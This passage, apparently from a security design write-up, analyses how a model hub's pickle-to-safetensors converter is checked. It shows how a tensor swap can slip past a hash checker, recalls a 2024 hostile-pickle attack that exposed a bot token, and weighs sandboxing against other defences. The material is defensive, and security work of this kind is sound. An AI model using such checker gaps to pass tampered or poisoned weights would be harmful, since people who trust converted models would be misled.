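| `data/3` | Second layer's bias | 1 | `00 00 80 3F` | D |

The method gives the right answer for the first two of these new files and the wrong answer for the others:

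| New file | Hashes, in the order above | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct copy | A, B, C, D | Accepted correctly |
| 0.25 changed to 0.26 | A, B, E, D | Rejected correctly |
| First layer's biases swapped with second layer's weights | A, C, B, D | Accepted wrongly |
| Correct copy of a model whose first grid was stored by column | F, B, C, D | Rejected wrongly |

The swap passes because both tensors occupy 8 bytes and both hashes appear in the original archive. The archive's entries have no tensor names, and the checker has not read the pickle that supplies them. Yet the swap changes what the model computes. Suppose the first layer's weighted sums are both 1, and the model does nothing else between its layers. The original model adds the biases to get 1.5 and 0, then calculates:

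1.5 × 2 + 0 × 0.25 + 1 = 4

After the swap, the first layer produces 3 and 1.25, and the result is:

3 × 0.5 + 1.25 × (−1) + 1 = 1.25

The last row of the table is a false alarm. The converter has to rearrange the grid row by row for the safetensors file, so the same eight numbers produce a different hash. A tensor that is a view of part of a larger storage causes the same problem, because `convert.py` copies only the part that the tensor uses, and the hash of that part does not match that of the whole storage.

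The checker also can't require every archive entry to appear in the new file, because the archive may contain optimizer state that the converter leaves out on purpose. A converter that dropped a tensor the model needs would therefore pass the check.

A parser that reads the pickle without calling its functions would solve most of these problems. It could rebuild each tensor from the archive and compare it with the converted tensor of the same name. An operator could also use this parser as the opener, but a checker built on the same code would have the same bugs, so two separately written parsers would be better. Hashes would still be useful for models the parser does not recognize, with a person reviewing any mismatch.

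The comparison matters less when each file has its own sandbox, because a hostile pickle can then alter only its own model, and the pickle's author could have put harmful weights in the original anyway. The comparison still protects someone who has tested the original model and assumes the converted copy is the same. It also catches most data that the opener added from elsewhere, such as the contents of a local file.

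### Alternatives to the four-process design

Each of the simpler options would have made the 2024 attack harder, and some would have prevented it:

| Approach | Would it have protected the bot token in 2024? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scan before converting | Only if the scanner recognized the file | Missed attacks and blocked harmless models |
| Convert on the owner's machine | Yes, with no hosted converter | Many models would stay unconverted |
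| Restricted loader only | Yes, unless the loader had a flaw | Some harmless models would not load |
| Refuse pickle uploads | Yes, if the hub also removed old pickles | Broken programs and more work for uploaders |
| Four processes | Yes | More software to build and maintain |

HiddenLayer recommends scanning models for malicious content before interacting with them "in any way". A static scan can reject known attacks before the file is loaded, but it would miss others. A hub that rejected every flagged model would also turn away many harmless ones, often those that most need converting because they still depend on pickle. A scan therefore works better as a filter in front of the sandbox than as a replacement for it.

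One advantage of converting on the owner's machine is that the person who made a pickle normally has no reason to fear it. The hub runs no untrusted code, and the owner uploads only the result. But the work can be awkward. In the forum thread *bin to safetensors without publishing it on hub?*, one user adapted Hugging Face's script to run locally, and another learned that the code would need changes to handle a model split into four files. Owners who have abandoned their models will not convert them at all. A volunteer who converts someone else's file takes on the hub's original risk, often on a laptop with personal credentials. The hub should still check the uploaded file, because the conversion happened elsewhere.

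Using the restricted loader is the easiest change to a hosted converter, and Hugging Face has already made it. But the bot token then depends on a single defence, and PyTorch has had to fix two serious flaws in that loader. The loader also has no effect on file-reading features in other formats, such as the HDF5 references that the 2026 intruder used.

Refusing pickle uploads would end the problem for new PyTorch files. It would also break programs that expect a pickle and stop people from sharing models that no safer format can yet represent. A gradual phase-out looks more practical now that newer repositories contain fewer pickles. The hub could require a safetensors copy with each new pickle, then convert the older files itself. It would still need a sandbox for those older files and for other formats that can run code or read local files.

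The four-process design takes more work to build than any of these, but it moves little extra data. For a 500-megabyte model, the current script writes the download, reads it, writes the new file, reads it back to check it and reads it again to upload it, which totals 2.5 gigabytes of reading and writing. The four-process design reads the original once more, bringing the total to 3 gigabytes, plus any copying between machines. The larger burdens are updating the checker as PyTorch changes and protecting the token issuer very carefully.

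A small hub can get much of the benefit by running the existing converter in a disposable virtual machine with no network or credentials, then uploading the result from a different machine. This would have kept the bot token away from HiddenLayer's model. Without the checker, though, the hub would have to trust that the converted file matched the original.
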